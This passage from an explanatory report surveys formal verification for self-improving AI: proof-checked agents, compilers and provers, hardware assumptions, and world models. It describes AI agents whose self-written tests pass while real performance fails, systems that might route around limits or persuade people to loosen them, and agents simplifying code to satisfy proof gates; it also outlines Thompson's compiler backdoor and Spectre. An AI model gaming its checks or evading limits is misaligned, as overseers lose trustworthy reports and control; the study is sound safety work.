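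The researchers then tested selected agents on 244 separate mathematics problems. The first agent solved 12.7%, the best agent from the fixed-task run solved 32.0%, and the best from the changing-task run solved 45.1%. The comparison somewhat favours the changing tasks, because the researchers tested nine agents from that run and only two from the other. They ran each version only once. A hand-designed system using a different language model solved 99.2%.

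So substantial improvement is possible with a fixed checker, but not assured. One agent from the ninth generation solved only 11.9%, slightly less than the original. Lean guarantees that each accepted proof is valid, but the choice of which agents to build on still depends on test scores.

### Agents that write their own tests

Most tasks have no checker like Lean that can decide whether an answer is right. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when agents write the tests as well as the program. Seven language models each wrote programs to play five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, a model could edit both its program and its tests. The researchers measured actual performance separately, under slightly different game conditions that the models never saw.

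All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the models' own tests, but 15 of them played worse than random moves. GPT-5.5's program for Pong got a perfect score on the model's own tests and the worst possible score in the game. Guo and colleagues stress that this mismatch doesn't require deliberate cheating, because a model can build the same mistaken assumption into both the program and its tests.

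They then added a hidden test that compared each new program with the current one. If the new program was clearly worse, the system kept the current one and told the model only that it had rejected the change. In the game Breakout, the average final score rose for all six models they tested this way, including from 7.9 to 30.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. Results varied widely between runs.

In a smaller comparison with an equal number of proposals, four models averaged 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with the hidden test. A gate that used the models' own tests, but also kept the old program after a rejection, averaged 13.9. Most of the gain in that comparison therefore came from keeping the old program. The hidden test also made mistakes. In one run it accepted a program that scored higher on the test but lower in actual play, 13.8 instead of 17.6.

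Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any gate that relies only on evidence the agent can see. If good and bad changes produce nearly the same evidence, the gate must often reject good changes or accept bad ones. More computing power can't remove this limit, because the evidence lacks the information needed to tell the changes apart. An outside test helps only if it supplies some of that information.

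### Will adaptable parts work around fixed ones?

Goertzel's objection that a capable system will work around its fixed parts or get people to change them applies to this whole approach. He adds that human goals are too ambiguous and changeable to copy precisely into a machine, and that AI overseers help only if their own motives are suitable. He gives reasons for this but presents it as a strong feeling, not a proof.

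A theorem about every permitted sequence of actions also covers every way the program might adapt. The monitor that forbids sending after reading allows a cleverer program the same sequences as a simpler one. If the system gets around the limit, something outside the theorem must have gone wrong. The policy may have left out a harmful action, the monitor may not have seen every action, or somebody may have changed the monitor. Designers can work on each of these problems separately, for instance by proving more about the monitor or by using hardware that runs only certified code.

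This answers Goertzel's objection about the machine better than his objection about people. L3M's rules prevent an agent from widening its own grant, but no theorem limits what it might persuade a person to grant. The metagoals he proposes instead have the same problem, because people could change them too. The two approaches are compatible. Limits on actions can still hold if a system's goals go wrong, and a system with stable, suitable goals has less reason to look for gaps in the limits.

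Operators can have ordinary reasons to loosen the limits on what programs may do. L3M's agents solved about a third fewer tasks without a shell, which gives their operators a reason to turn it on.

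## Has any program been verified through its own improvement?

Compilers and proof checkers have kept a proved guarantee while new versions replaced the old ones. A compiler translates the source code people write into the machine code a processor runs. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so that it can translate itself.

### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler must preserve what a program does, but it may change how the program does it. For example, it can replace multiplication by 8 with a faster instruction that shifts binary digits three places to the left. A compiler is correct if, for every source program P, the machine code it produces gives only outputs that P could give.

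Let S be a compiler's source code, and suppose its designers have proved that S describes a correct compiler. Let M₀ be the first machine-code version, and let Mₙ₊₁ be the program Mₙ produces when it compiles S.

1. M₀ is correct.
2. Suppose Mₙ is correct. It produced Mₙ₊₁ from S, so Mₙ₊₁ gives only outputs that S could give.
3. The only outputs S could give are correct translations, so Mₙ₊₁ is also correct.
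4. By induction, every version is correct.

Chlipala (2026) explains in *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* that this works because the compiler's theorem covers every program, including the compiler itself. Nobody has to write a new proof for each round.

But if S always gives the same output for the same input, the improvement soon stops, because M₁ and M₂ are identical. Both are the translation of S that S itself specifies. Further improvement is possible only if programmers change S and prove the new version correct, or if S searches for better translations, so that a faster compiler can find more of them in the same time.

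### A backdoor that the source code doesn't show

The induction needs M₀ to be correct, and a proof about S doesn't establish this. In his 1984 Turing Award lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed how an attacker could exploit the gap:

1. Change the compiler's source code so that it recognises some important program, such as the one that checks passwords, and secretly adds a backdoor to it.
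2. Change the source code again so that the compiler also recognises its own source and adds both changes to that.
3. Compile this source code and install the resulting compiler everywhere.
4. Restore the original source code.

The source code of the compiler and the password program is now clean, and a proof about either would be valid. But the installed compiler still adds the backdoor to the password program, and it adds the code that does this to every compiler it compiles. The induction now preserves the backdoor, because a contaminated Mₙ turns a clean S into a contaminated Mₙ₊₁. Likewise, if the current version of a self-improving system translates its successor's source code, reading that code is not enough to verify the successor.

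### How CakeML produced its own machine code

Proofs have prevented errors in compilers. When Yang and colleagues tested a range of C compilers in 2011, they found flaws in all of them except the verified part of CompCert. But CompCert can't compile itself, because its designers wrote it in the language of the proof assistant Coq.

In *CakeML* (2014), Kumar, Myreen and colleagues reported what they believed was the first formally verified compiler to compile itself. It compiles a large part of Standard ML, a general-purpose programming language. Their system reads a program, compiles it, runs it and prints the result. They proved that it prints only what the language definition permits and runs forever only if the program does, though it may stop early with an out-of-memory error.

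In that version, they verified the last stage of translation separately, by a more manual method. Tan, Myreen and colleagues (2019), in *The Verified CakeML Compiler Backend*, describe a second version in which the whole compiler translates itself into machine code. All of this happens inside the theorem prover HOL4:

1. The designers define the compiler as a mathematical function and prove that its output behaves like its input, for every program.
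2. A tool turns this function into a CakeML source program and proves that the program computes the function.
3. HOL4 works out the value of the function for that source program. It does this by logical inference, so the result is a theorem stating that the compiler, given this program, produces these particular bytes.
4. By step 1, the bytes behave like the source program, and by step 2, the source program computes the compiler function. The bytes are therefore a correct compiler.

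The process uses no earlier CakeML compiler, so an attacker has none to contaminate. Kumar (2016), in *Self-compilation and self-verification*, points out that an attacker using Thompson's trick would have to target the theorem prover instead, for instance by making it export machine code that differs from the code in the theorem. A second theorem prover could check the proofs independently, but their size makes this difficult in practice. The version Kumar describes also requires trusting an ordinary C compiler, which compiles the 30-line program that loads the verified code.

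For the second version, translating the function into source code took about nine hours, and working out the machine code took another 24 to 30. The proofs are about 100,000 lines long. One stage, which decides what to keep in the processor's registers, was too slow to carry out by logical inference, so Tan and colleagues had an ordinary program find the answers and used HOL4 only to check them.

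They used the correctness theorem once, to show that M₀ is correct. They did not prove the next round, in which M₀ runs on a real machine and somebody runs its output. That would require a formal description of how an operating system links and loads programs, and they thought a proof without one would add little. The induction covers any number of rounds, but the formal proof for this version covers only the first step.

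The theorem holds for any amount of memory only because it allows a compiled program to stop early when memory runs out. Three of 16 test programs stopped early when given 10 megabytes for their data. Myreen (2021), in *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems*, calls this exception an "irritating get-out clause" and describes a later method for proving how much memory a particular program needs. The exception is fairly harmless for a system that gains hardware, since more memory makes early stops rarer and can't make an output wrong.

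### Milawa and its eleven levels

A proof checker, unlike a compiler, can improve by accepting proofs that its earlier version would have rejected. Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis built at the University of Texas at Austin, improves in this way ten times.

Davis (2009), in *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover*, starts with a very simple checker, Level 1, which accepts only proofs written out in the most basic steps. People can read its code and convince themselves it is right. Each higher level accepts new kinds of step. For example, going from "(A or B) or C" to "A or (B or C)" takes eight steps at Level 1 but only one at Level 2. At Level 11, one step can split a problem into cases and simplify each one using earlier theorems.

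Before Milawa switches to a new checker, it requires a proof of a statement that Davis calls fidelity:

whenever the new checker accepts a proof of φ, there is a Level 1 proof of φ.

The checker in use at the time has to accept this proof. Every level is then trustworthy if Level 1 is:

1. Whatever Level 1 proves is true.
2. Suppose that the current checker accepts a statement only if it has a Level 1 proof.
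3. The current checker has accepted the fidelity statement for the new checker. That statement therefore has a Level 1 proof, so it is true.
4. So the new checker, too, accepts a statement only if it has a Level 1 proof.

Davis used the Level 11 prover to find the fidelity proofs, then translated them for the lower levels to check. He didn't want to rely on the finished prover to verify itself, which he compares to asking someone "Do you ever lie?" Level 1 checked the proof about Level 2, Level 2 checked the proof about Level 3, and so on. A Level 1 proof about the whole prover would have been too large for his computers to construct. Even his plan for the proof, which he first worked out in an existing theorem prover, contained about 2,700 definitions and 11,600 lemmas.

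Once Milawa has switched, nobody has to produce the Level 1 proofs. In his summary *Milawa*, Davis's supervisor Moore stresses that Davis proved they exist. Milawa therefore avoids a restriction of the fixed checkers described earlier, which have to read every proof in full.

Davis relied on human readers to confirm that Level 1 was correct. Davis and Myreen (2015) replaced this human check with a proof in HOL4, presented in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*. They proved that Milawa's logic yields only true statements, that its 1,700-line core program follows that logic, and that Jitawa, the software underneath, runs the core program correctly. Jitawa consists of 8,200 lines of verified machine code and 200 lines of unverified C that set up its memory. Their final theorem is that Milawa, running on Jitawa, never accepts a false statement, however often it switches checkers.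 The theorem assumes that the processor executes instructions as their model specifies.

### Why Löb's theorem doesn't stop them

CakeML avoids the Löbian obstacle because it never has to prove that its own theory is reliable. Its theorem states that two programs behave alike, and the compiler doesn't act on proofs it finds while running.

Milawa does reason about proofs, but its fidelity proofs only compare two checkers. Davis built the step from "provable" to "true" into the command that switches checkers. The justification for that step comes from outside Milawa, first from people who read the code and later from a proof in HOL4. Löb's theorem allows this because HOL4's logic is stronger than Milawa's.

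Level 11 can't prove anything that Level 1 couldn't prove with unlimited time and memory. On a real machine, Level 11 can still prove far more because its proofs are much shorter. Extra hardware doesn't weaken the guarantee, which covers proofs of any length.

Kumar has worked on a prover that could verify its own machine code. He had to assume that a suitable universe of sets exists, which HOL can't prove. He also warns that a faulty prover might wrongly verify itself because of the fault the proof was supposed to rule out.

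### A compiler that searches for its own improvements

Adam Chlipala, who has built several verified compilers, wants researchers to build one that compiles itself and uses large amounts of parallel computing to search for better translations. There is an economic reason to try, because compilers produce the code that runs AI models, and better code means companies need fewer data centres. He presents this as a research problem and has not yet built such a compiler.

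The induction would matter more if the compiler searched for faster translations. A compiler that makes itself twice as fast can examine twice as many translations in the next round, and extra hardware has the same effect. Trying every sequence of instructions would still bring only modest gains, because the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length, so the compiler would need better search methods.

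The search wouldn't need a proof if a verified checker confirmed each translation it found, as HOL4 did for CakeML's registers. Parallelism is harder, because CakeML's proofs assume the program runs on a single processor. Chlipala also knows of few compilers, verified or not, that use parallel computing on a scale close to that of deep learning.

### Correct answers that reveal secrets

Chlipala warns that such a compiler could meet its specification and still do harm. A compiler's specification allows many correct translations, which designers want so that the compiler can find new optimisations. But the specification doesn't limit what the compiler's choice among them may depend on.

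He illustrates the danger with an email server that may list an employee's messages in any order. The specification allows the server to choose the order based on what is in the boss's inbox, so the employee could learn something about that inbox. A compiler that serves many customers could leak their source code in the same way. If a program has 8,000 places where either of two instructions would work equally well, the compiler could use those choices to hide 8,000 bits, or a kilobyte, of another customer's code in a correct translation. The induction doesn't prevent this, because it preserves only what the specification requires.

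Requiring a single correct answer for each input would close this leak, but Chlipala's other warning is about information that escapes through timing. The email server might always give the same list but take longer when the boss's inbox is full. Another program on the same computer might also learn something from when the server writes to memory, even if the total time is the same. (Some processors leak information through timing in ways of their own.)

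A compiler that searches for faster code may introduce a timing leak that nobody intended. Suppose a program checks a password of eight lower-case letters, and its programmer made it compare all eight every time. Stopping at the first wrong letter gives the same answers sooner, so the search would favour that version, and a specification that covers only the answers would allow it. But an attacker who can measure the time could then find the letters one by one, with at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses instead of up to 209 billion.

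### A menu of permitted behaviours

Chlipala's remedy is to let the system choose, but only from a menu of deterministic behaviours that are each safe. The difference lies in the order of the choices:

- Under the loose specification, for every input, the system may give any answer that is correct for that input.
- Under the menu, the system picks one function, and that function determines the answer for every input.

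For the email server, the menu might contain "sort by date", "sort by sender" and "sort by subject". Each of these depends only on messages that the employee may see, so once the server has picked one, the order can't reveal anything about the boss. In Chlipala's words, the system "gets to surprise us exactly once". To prevent timing leaks as well, each function's running time and pattern of memory use would have to depend only on messages that the employee may see.

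He and his colleagues have already used a version of this idea to prove that compilers don't introduce timing leaks. In each run, the compiler must choose one deterministic behaviour, and the choice may depend only on information that isn't secret. Otherwise the choice itself could leak secrets. A server that picked from the three sorting rules after reading the boss's mail would reveal less than two bits, but a compiler with 2^8000 possible translations could leak the whole kilobyte.

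Designers could define the menu by a language or a property instead of a written list, and it could then include behaviours that only a larger machine can find. But a system that gains hardware will have reason to choose again, and each new choice is another chance to leak information. Its search would also need a limit in steps instead of seconds, because a one-minute search may find different translations on a busy machine than on an idle one.

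Chlipala hopes the same pattern could help with AI safety more generally. He imagines a menu of designs for future factories, all of which respect human rights. Somebody would first have to define "respects human rights" precisely enough to prove that every design on the menu does so.

### From compilers to general AI

People designed every version of CakeML and Milawa and guided the proofs. The systems carried out those improvements, but neither shows that a system can both invent a better successor and prove it correct.

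Compilers are also unusually easy to specify. Every later version has to do exactly what the first one did, and only its speed and memory use may change. A self-improving AI system could safely use a verified compiler on its own code and get the same answers sooner. But to become better at medicine or engineering, it has to give different answers, and a theorem about unchanged behaviour doesn't cover that.

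Milawa is a closer model, because its behaviour does change. Level 11 accepts proofs that Level 1 rejects, yet both meet the same requirement, which is to accept only statements that have a Level 1 proof. Similarly, a stronger version of a chess program must play different moves, but its designers could still prove that every version plays only legal ones. The limits on memory, files and spending in earlier sections are requirements of this type and could remain in force through any number of improvements.

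However, a program can follow the rules of chess and still play badly, and an AI system can stay within a spending limit and still spend money unwisely. To ensure good behaviour, designers would need a precise definition of it that remains right as the system becomes more capable. Chlipala thinks it is still an open question whether deep learning systems would meet a good definition even if somebody found one. He suggests that researchers also consider designing AI systems from the start to be easier to specify and prove things about.

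## Does a proof survive a change of hardware?

The theorems about CakeML and Milawa assume that the processor carries out each instruction as a mathematical model describes. Nearly every proof about software makes a similar assumption, so its full statement has this form:

for every machine H that fits the hardware model M, program P meets its specification on H.

A proof of a program's correctness shows that the program meets its specification on any machine that fits a given hardware model. The proof remains valid when the hardware changes, but it may not apply to the new machine. If the new machine fits the model, as a faster chip that gives the same results does, the guarantee carries over with no extra work. If it doesn't fit, the program may fail even though its code hasn't changed. Designers can loosen the model so that more future machines fit it, but they can then prove less about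 each program.

### More processor cores

Two programs share the memory pool and must never use it at the same time. Each sets its own flag and then checks the other's. Both flags start at 0.

```
program 1:                program 2:
    flag1 = 1                 flag2 = 1
    if flag2 == 0:            if flag1 == 0:
        use the pool              use the pool
```

Suppose both programs used the pool. One of them set its flag last, when the other flag was already 1. It then checked the other flag, found a 1, and didn't use the pool, which is a contradiction. So at most one program can use the pool at a time, and it's possible that neither does.

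This proof assumes that each write takes effect before the next read, which is true when the programs take turns on one core. This assumption can fail on two cores, because an Intel or AMD core puts its writes in a small private queue and may carry out the next read before those writes reach shared memory. Both programs can then read 0 and use the pool together. Programmers can prevent this with a fence, an instruction that makes the core empty its queue before it continues.

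Arm processors allow more reordering of memory operations than Intel processors do. If an Intel core writes a message and then sets a "ready" flag, the two writes reach other cores in that order. On an Arm chip, the flag may arrive first unless the program contains extra ordering instructions, called fences. Designers who expect to switch chips could prove their program correct for a model that allows every reordering found on either one. The program would probably need more fences, which would slow it down.

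### More machines

A program spread over several machines also depends on a network that may lose, delay, duplicate or reorder messages. Two projects published in 2015, IronFleet and Verdi, proved working distributed systems correct under these conditions.

IronFleet, by Chris Hawblitzel and colleagues at Microsoft Research, includes a service that keeps copies of the same data on several machines. An update goes through only if more than half of the machines vote for it. Any two majorities share at least one machine, so two conflicting updates can't both go through unless some machine votes for both. The real protocol has several rounds of voting, but its proof uses the same overlap. Lost messages can delay an update but can't produce a conflict. To prove that the service eventually answers, Hawblitzel and colleagues also had to assume, among other things, that enough machines keep running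 and that the network eventually delivers messages promptly.

Verdi, by James Wilcox and colleagues at the University of Washington, lets engineers prove a program correct for a reliable network and then convert it for a less reliable one. For example, one conversion numbers every message so that the receiver can ignore duplicates. Wilcox and colleagues proved that this conversion preserves the program's guarantees, so engineers don't have to redo the original proof.

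Like the token ring proof, these proofs cover any number of machines, but they apply only while the list of machines stays fixed. A system that adds hardware has to change that list as it runs. If D and E join machines A, B and C, then C, D and E may learn of the change before A and B do. A and B are still a majority of the old three, while C, D and E are a majority of the new five. Because these majorities share no member, they could approve conflicting updates. Raft, a protocol that Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout published in 2014, can avoid this by requiring majorities of both lists during the switch. Designers therefore need a proof that covers the switch as well as each size.

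In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues reported 16 bugs in three verified systems, including IronFleet and Verdi. They found none in the distributed protocols. Most were at the boundary between verified code and the unverified software around it, where one of the proof's assumptions was wrong.

### New instructions and new arithmetic

A chip with a different instruction set needs new machine code. A verified compiler can produce it, and CakeML already supports several processor families, so a proof about the source program can still hold on the new chip. For a family CakeML doesn't support, somebody has to model the instructions and prove the last stage of compilation correct for them.

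The chip may also fail to match its description. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor got some divisions wrong. It gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. A proof that assumed correct division was still valid, but it didn't apply to a Pentium when it divided the affected numbers. Chip makers have since used formal proofs to check the arithmetic units of many processors.

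Even two correct chips can give different answers, because each rounds numbers to fit a fixed number of bits. One 16-bit format common on AI chips can represent only even whole numbers just above 2,048. Adding 1 to 2,048 therefore gives 2,048, and adding another 1 gives 2,048 again. But adding the two 1s first and then 2,048 gives 2,050. A new chip may add numbers in a different order from the old one, so a program that acts only when a total exceeds 2,048 could act on one chip and not on the other. A proof can cover both chips if it treats each result as a range that includes the result of every order of addition.

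### Leaks and physical faults

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two types of attack on the way processors work ahead. One form of Spectre exploits code like this, where `table` has 100 entries and the attacker chooses i:

```
if i < 100:
    x = table[i]
    y = other[x * 512]
```

1. The attacker runs the code many times with small values of i, so that the processor predicts that the test will succeed.
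2. The attacker then chooses an i that points past the table to a secret byte.
3. Before the result of the test is ready, the processor carries out the next two lines. It reads the secret byte x, and then a location in `other` that depends on x.
4. The test fails and the processor discards both results. But a copy of the second location's contents stays in the cache, a small, fast memory.
5. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 possible locations. The fastest one reveals the secret.

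Standard hardware models left out instructions that the processor starts and then discards. A program that never reads outside a table in such a model can still do so on a real processor, through those discarded instructions. Jann Horn of Google used eBPF, the restricted Linux language described earlier, to read the kernel's memory in this way, and Linux's developers then strengthened the verifier. Meltdown let ordinary programs read the kernel's memory on many Intel chips. These guarantees failed without any change of hardware because the models had been incomplete from the start.

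Physical faults can also change the data. Repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues produced such errors in 110 of 129 memory modules. If the pool program has a limit of 100 and `used` is 96, one flipped bit can turn 96 into 32. The program would then hand out up to 68 more units, for a total of 164.

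Adding machines to a system makes it more likely that at least one is faulty. Google engineers reported in 2021 that a few processor cores in every several thousand machines sometimes gave wrong answers without warning. If one machine in 2,000 is faulty, the chance that a system contains at least one faulty machine is 0.05% with a single machine, about 39% with 1,000 and over 99% with 10,000. Assuming perfect hardware in a proof may therefore be reasonable for one computer but not for a large data centre. IronFleet's proof covers machines that stop, but not machines that send false votes. Other protocols can tolerate false votes as long as fewer than a third of the machines are faulty.

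### What the seL4 proofs assume

The seL4 microkernel is a very small operating-system kernel whose developers have proved that its code meets its specification. Drones and electric cars already use it. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the proofs apply, several of which depend on the hardware:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The processor works as the formal model predicts | A design error, tampering or a cosmic ray |
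| Caches and address translation don't affect what the kernel does | Mistakes in the low-level code that manages them, about 340 lines of assembly on Arm |
| Devices that write directly to memory are absent or behave correctly | A new device whose unverified driver lets it overwrite the kernel |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in the right state | An error in that code |
| The model includes every channel through which secrets could leak | Leaks through timing, which the model leaves out |

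The last assumption applies only to the proof that seL4 keeps data confidential. The developers know this assumption is false, so they claim confidentiality only for the channels in the model. The assumption about devices matters to a system that adds hardware, because graphics processors and fast network cards normally write directly to memory.

The proofs also cover only one core. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, reports that work is under way to verify a multikernel, in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel. In 2022 Mcleod, in *Multiprocessing on seL4 with verified kernels*, described a proof for a single kernel shared by all the cores as a long way away and expected a verified multikernel significantly sooner. So a machine with more cores may need a different kernel design as well as a new proof.

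Moving a proof to another processor family takes further work. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that a version of seL4 for systems that mix critical and less critical tasks now has a correctness proof on RISC-V, an open processor design. The developers will next adapt that proof to 64-bit Arm. They have also completed the confidentiality proof for standard seL4 on 64-bit Arm. Version 17.0.0 fixed problems, some of which Anthropic had reported, in unverified configurations and in code outside the scope of the proofs.

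Even a complete set of proofs would leave seL4 dependent on the chip. If the hardware has a bug, or an attacker uses Rowhammer, Heiser writes, "all bets are off". Sison (2026) explains in *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* that timing leaks are a problem because even an ordinary memory access changes the cache. Sison and colleagues are working on a proof that seL4 can block such leaks, but the proof requires the processor to provide suitable operations, so the guarantee would not hold on a later chip without them.

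### Hardware with its own proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want hardware to meet the same standard as software. Their "provably compliant hardware" would come with a proof that it meets a specification, and would run only programs that have their own proofs. AI systems could write the programs and the proofs, but not the proof checker. The rule would also cover the machines that make chips, so factories would sell AI processors only after automated safety checks.

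A system that adds its own hardware could use this to screen new machines, admitting each one only with a proof that it fits M. If the first machine fits M, then by induction every later one does too, and theorems that assume M still apply.

The hard part is proving that a physical object fits a model. If the model M leaves out the cache, a proof that the design fits M won't reveal a leak through the cache. A proof about a design also doesn't establish that the factory followed the design. Tegmark and Omohundro describe an attack that hides a capacitor on a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a backdoor.

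They list these difficulties as open problems. Researchers would need to bound the error between a physical device and its formal model, and ideally prove that sensors will detect every physically possible attack. A device could erase its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering, but an attacker could exploit this protection to disable the device.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof is enough. They reason that computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI might find it. This is right for a fixed machine with a complete model, since checking every state would count as a proof, but it doesn't follow for a system that can keep growing. If set theory is consistent, the earlier program that searches it for a contradiction is safe on machines of every size, but set theory can't prove that the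 program is safe on all of them.

### Adding hardware in stages

A hardware model doesn't have to cover every future machine if designers add hardware in stages. In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, Omohundro (2013) proposes starting with limited systems that are provably safe. People would use these to design less limited successors and prove the successors safe before building them. He compares this to building a stone arch, which needs a wooden frame to hold the stones until it is complete.

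Designers could add hardware in stages. At each stage, they would model the next group of machines, prove the successor safe on them, and only then switch them on. This is much easier than predicting all future hardware, but the system can't expand until each proof is finished.

The system must also be unable to skip a stage. In *Autonomous technology and the greater human good*, Omohundro argues that approximately rational systems tend to acquire resources and protect themselves unless people design them very carefully. Such a system would have reason to take more hardware before the next proof was ready. If an early system must itself approve a successor that acts on its own proofs, the early system faces the Löbian obstacle.

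### A model of the world

Even a perfect model of the computer wouldn't show whether opening a sluice will flood a village. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework that includes the surroundings. A world model describes what each output from the AI system would cause, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof of safety or a limit on the probability of harm. The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, so it must include any computers the system could rent or build that could affect safety.

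Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide. A neural network that simulates the world ranks low because people can't inspect its workings. Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. At the top level, designers use no world model and instead prove that the specification holds in every possible world.

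One system can combine several levels. Designers might model a sensor strictly but allow for a wide range of human behaviour, and require the verifier to prove the system safe for every behaviour in that range.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple way to allow for a faulty model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps gives a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the system stays safe. With ε at one in a million, a system that takes 1,000 steps a day is at least 99.9% likely to stay safe for the day. If faster hardware lets it take a million steps a day, with the same risk of error at each step, that guarantee falls to about 37%, although the proof is still valid.

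### Is the world too complicated to model?

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that strong guarantees about physical and social effects cannot be achieved in the near term. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but their proof covered errors in the program, not whether the lander would land safely. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of that risk.

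Safety is harder to prove in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro hope for DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make anything dangerous, but Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus affects a person would require simulating the whole body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and the human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation also needs data about its starting state, and Google's scan of about a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

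Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" may be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. For viruses, she suggests checking whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, by modelling how each one interacts with each protein on the cell's surface. If none could, the virus can't infect anyone. This check would be incomplete in that it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

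Her suggestion avoids simulating a body, but the modelling is still beyond current methods, and the guarantee is narrower than "this DNA is harmless". Dickson points out that somebody could also do harm by inserting DNA directly into human cells.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general objection by pointing out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI system would need an accurate world model to carry out a complicated, dangerous plan, so such models must be possible. This second argument is weaker, because a model good enough for one plan may not be good enough for a safety proof, which has to cover every plan.

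Ammann also recommends monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler backup if observations contradict the model. A LessWrong commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* objects that monitoring would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. But the guarantee assumes that the model is right, and monitoring tests that assumption. Monitoring can still miss an error that gives no warning before it causes harm.

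Dickson also asks how anyone can know that a machine is the one described in the proof, a problem that applies directly to new hardware. Checking every wire and transistor may be impossible in practice, and a remote user can't inspect the machine at all. He concludes that guarantees about physical systems would require intensive, continuous inspection. Ammann suggests using cryptographic authentication to link a proof to a particular system, but agrees that people must also be able to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware. Identifying a chip by its secret key doesn't show that the factory built it correctly.

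Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She recommends it for areas that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids. Computer hardware is a better candidate than the human body because engineers can design it without features that are hard to model, though this may make the machine slower.

### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

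The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. It hoped this would build support for releasing powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the Safeguarded AI programme had dropped its plan to fund a team developing specialised AI for the work, because general models were improving faster than expected. The programme's revised plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million set aside for that team to software tools that help AI agents write formal models and proofs. Ammann, who now directs the programme, considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less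 likely than before. The programme will concentrate on cybersecurity first and is due to end in late 2027.

Ammann's list of possible applications includes many of the problems described above: memory ordering on multicore processors, caches, checking that chips match their instruction descriptions, verifying firmware against hardware models, and distributed protocols. When she published the plan, ARIA had committed all of its funding for tools but not all of its funding for applications.

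## Can checking keep pace with larger programs and neural networks?

ARIA is paying for better proof tools because proofs about software have been very expensive. The work has three parts, which grow in different ways. Writing the specification takes longer when the program should do a wider range of things. Finding the proof requires a search that can take exponentially longer as the program gets larger. Running a proof checker on the result takes time roughly proportional to the proof's length.

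A machine a thousand times faster can check proofs about a thousand times as long, but it may find proofs only slightly longer than before. Faster hardware alone doesn't help a person who is still working out what to require of the system.

### What seL4 cost

The seL4 microkernel shows how much effort verification took when people did the work. Klein (2009) believed its correctness proof was the first for a complete, general-purpose operating-system kernel.

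The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed it, verified 7,500 of the C lines with a proof of 200,000 lines, or about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. Design, documentation, programming and verification took about 25 person-years, including much new research. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the proof effort alone at about 20 person-years. Even if that effort grew only in proportion to the length of the code, proving a program of a million lines would take about 2,700 person-years.

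### Proofs written by AI

Language models can now do much of this work. They still make mistakes, but the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that these matter little for proofs, because the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small model (7 billion parameters) on existing seL4 proofs and tested it on 660 seL4 theorems whose proofs it had not seen. It proved 51.67% of them. The best earlier result was 27.06%, by GPT-4 on a different selection of 340 theorems. Zhang's model received definitions and previously proved theorems that people had prepared, so its score doesn't mean it could have done half of the original work.

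*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, in which an agent has to write both the program and the proofs. It contains 43 Lean projects based on real software, with 2,705 specifications in total, and gives each agent 90 minutes per project. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects, so a gate that required every proof would have rejected the other 16.

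The hardest specifications to prove depended on long chains of intermediate theorems. In one comparison, agents proved 83.9% of the specifications that needed no intermediate theorem, but only 50.6% of those that needed a chain of four or more. Ye and colleagues found that agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of looking for invariants that several of them shared. The tests used Claude Opus 4.8, and newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5 may do better.

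In five cases, an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler one of its own. It proved all the specifications but gave up some speed. A self-improving system whose gate requires proofs would have the same reason to choose slower programs, and could lose part of the benefit of its new hardware.

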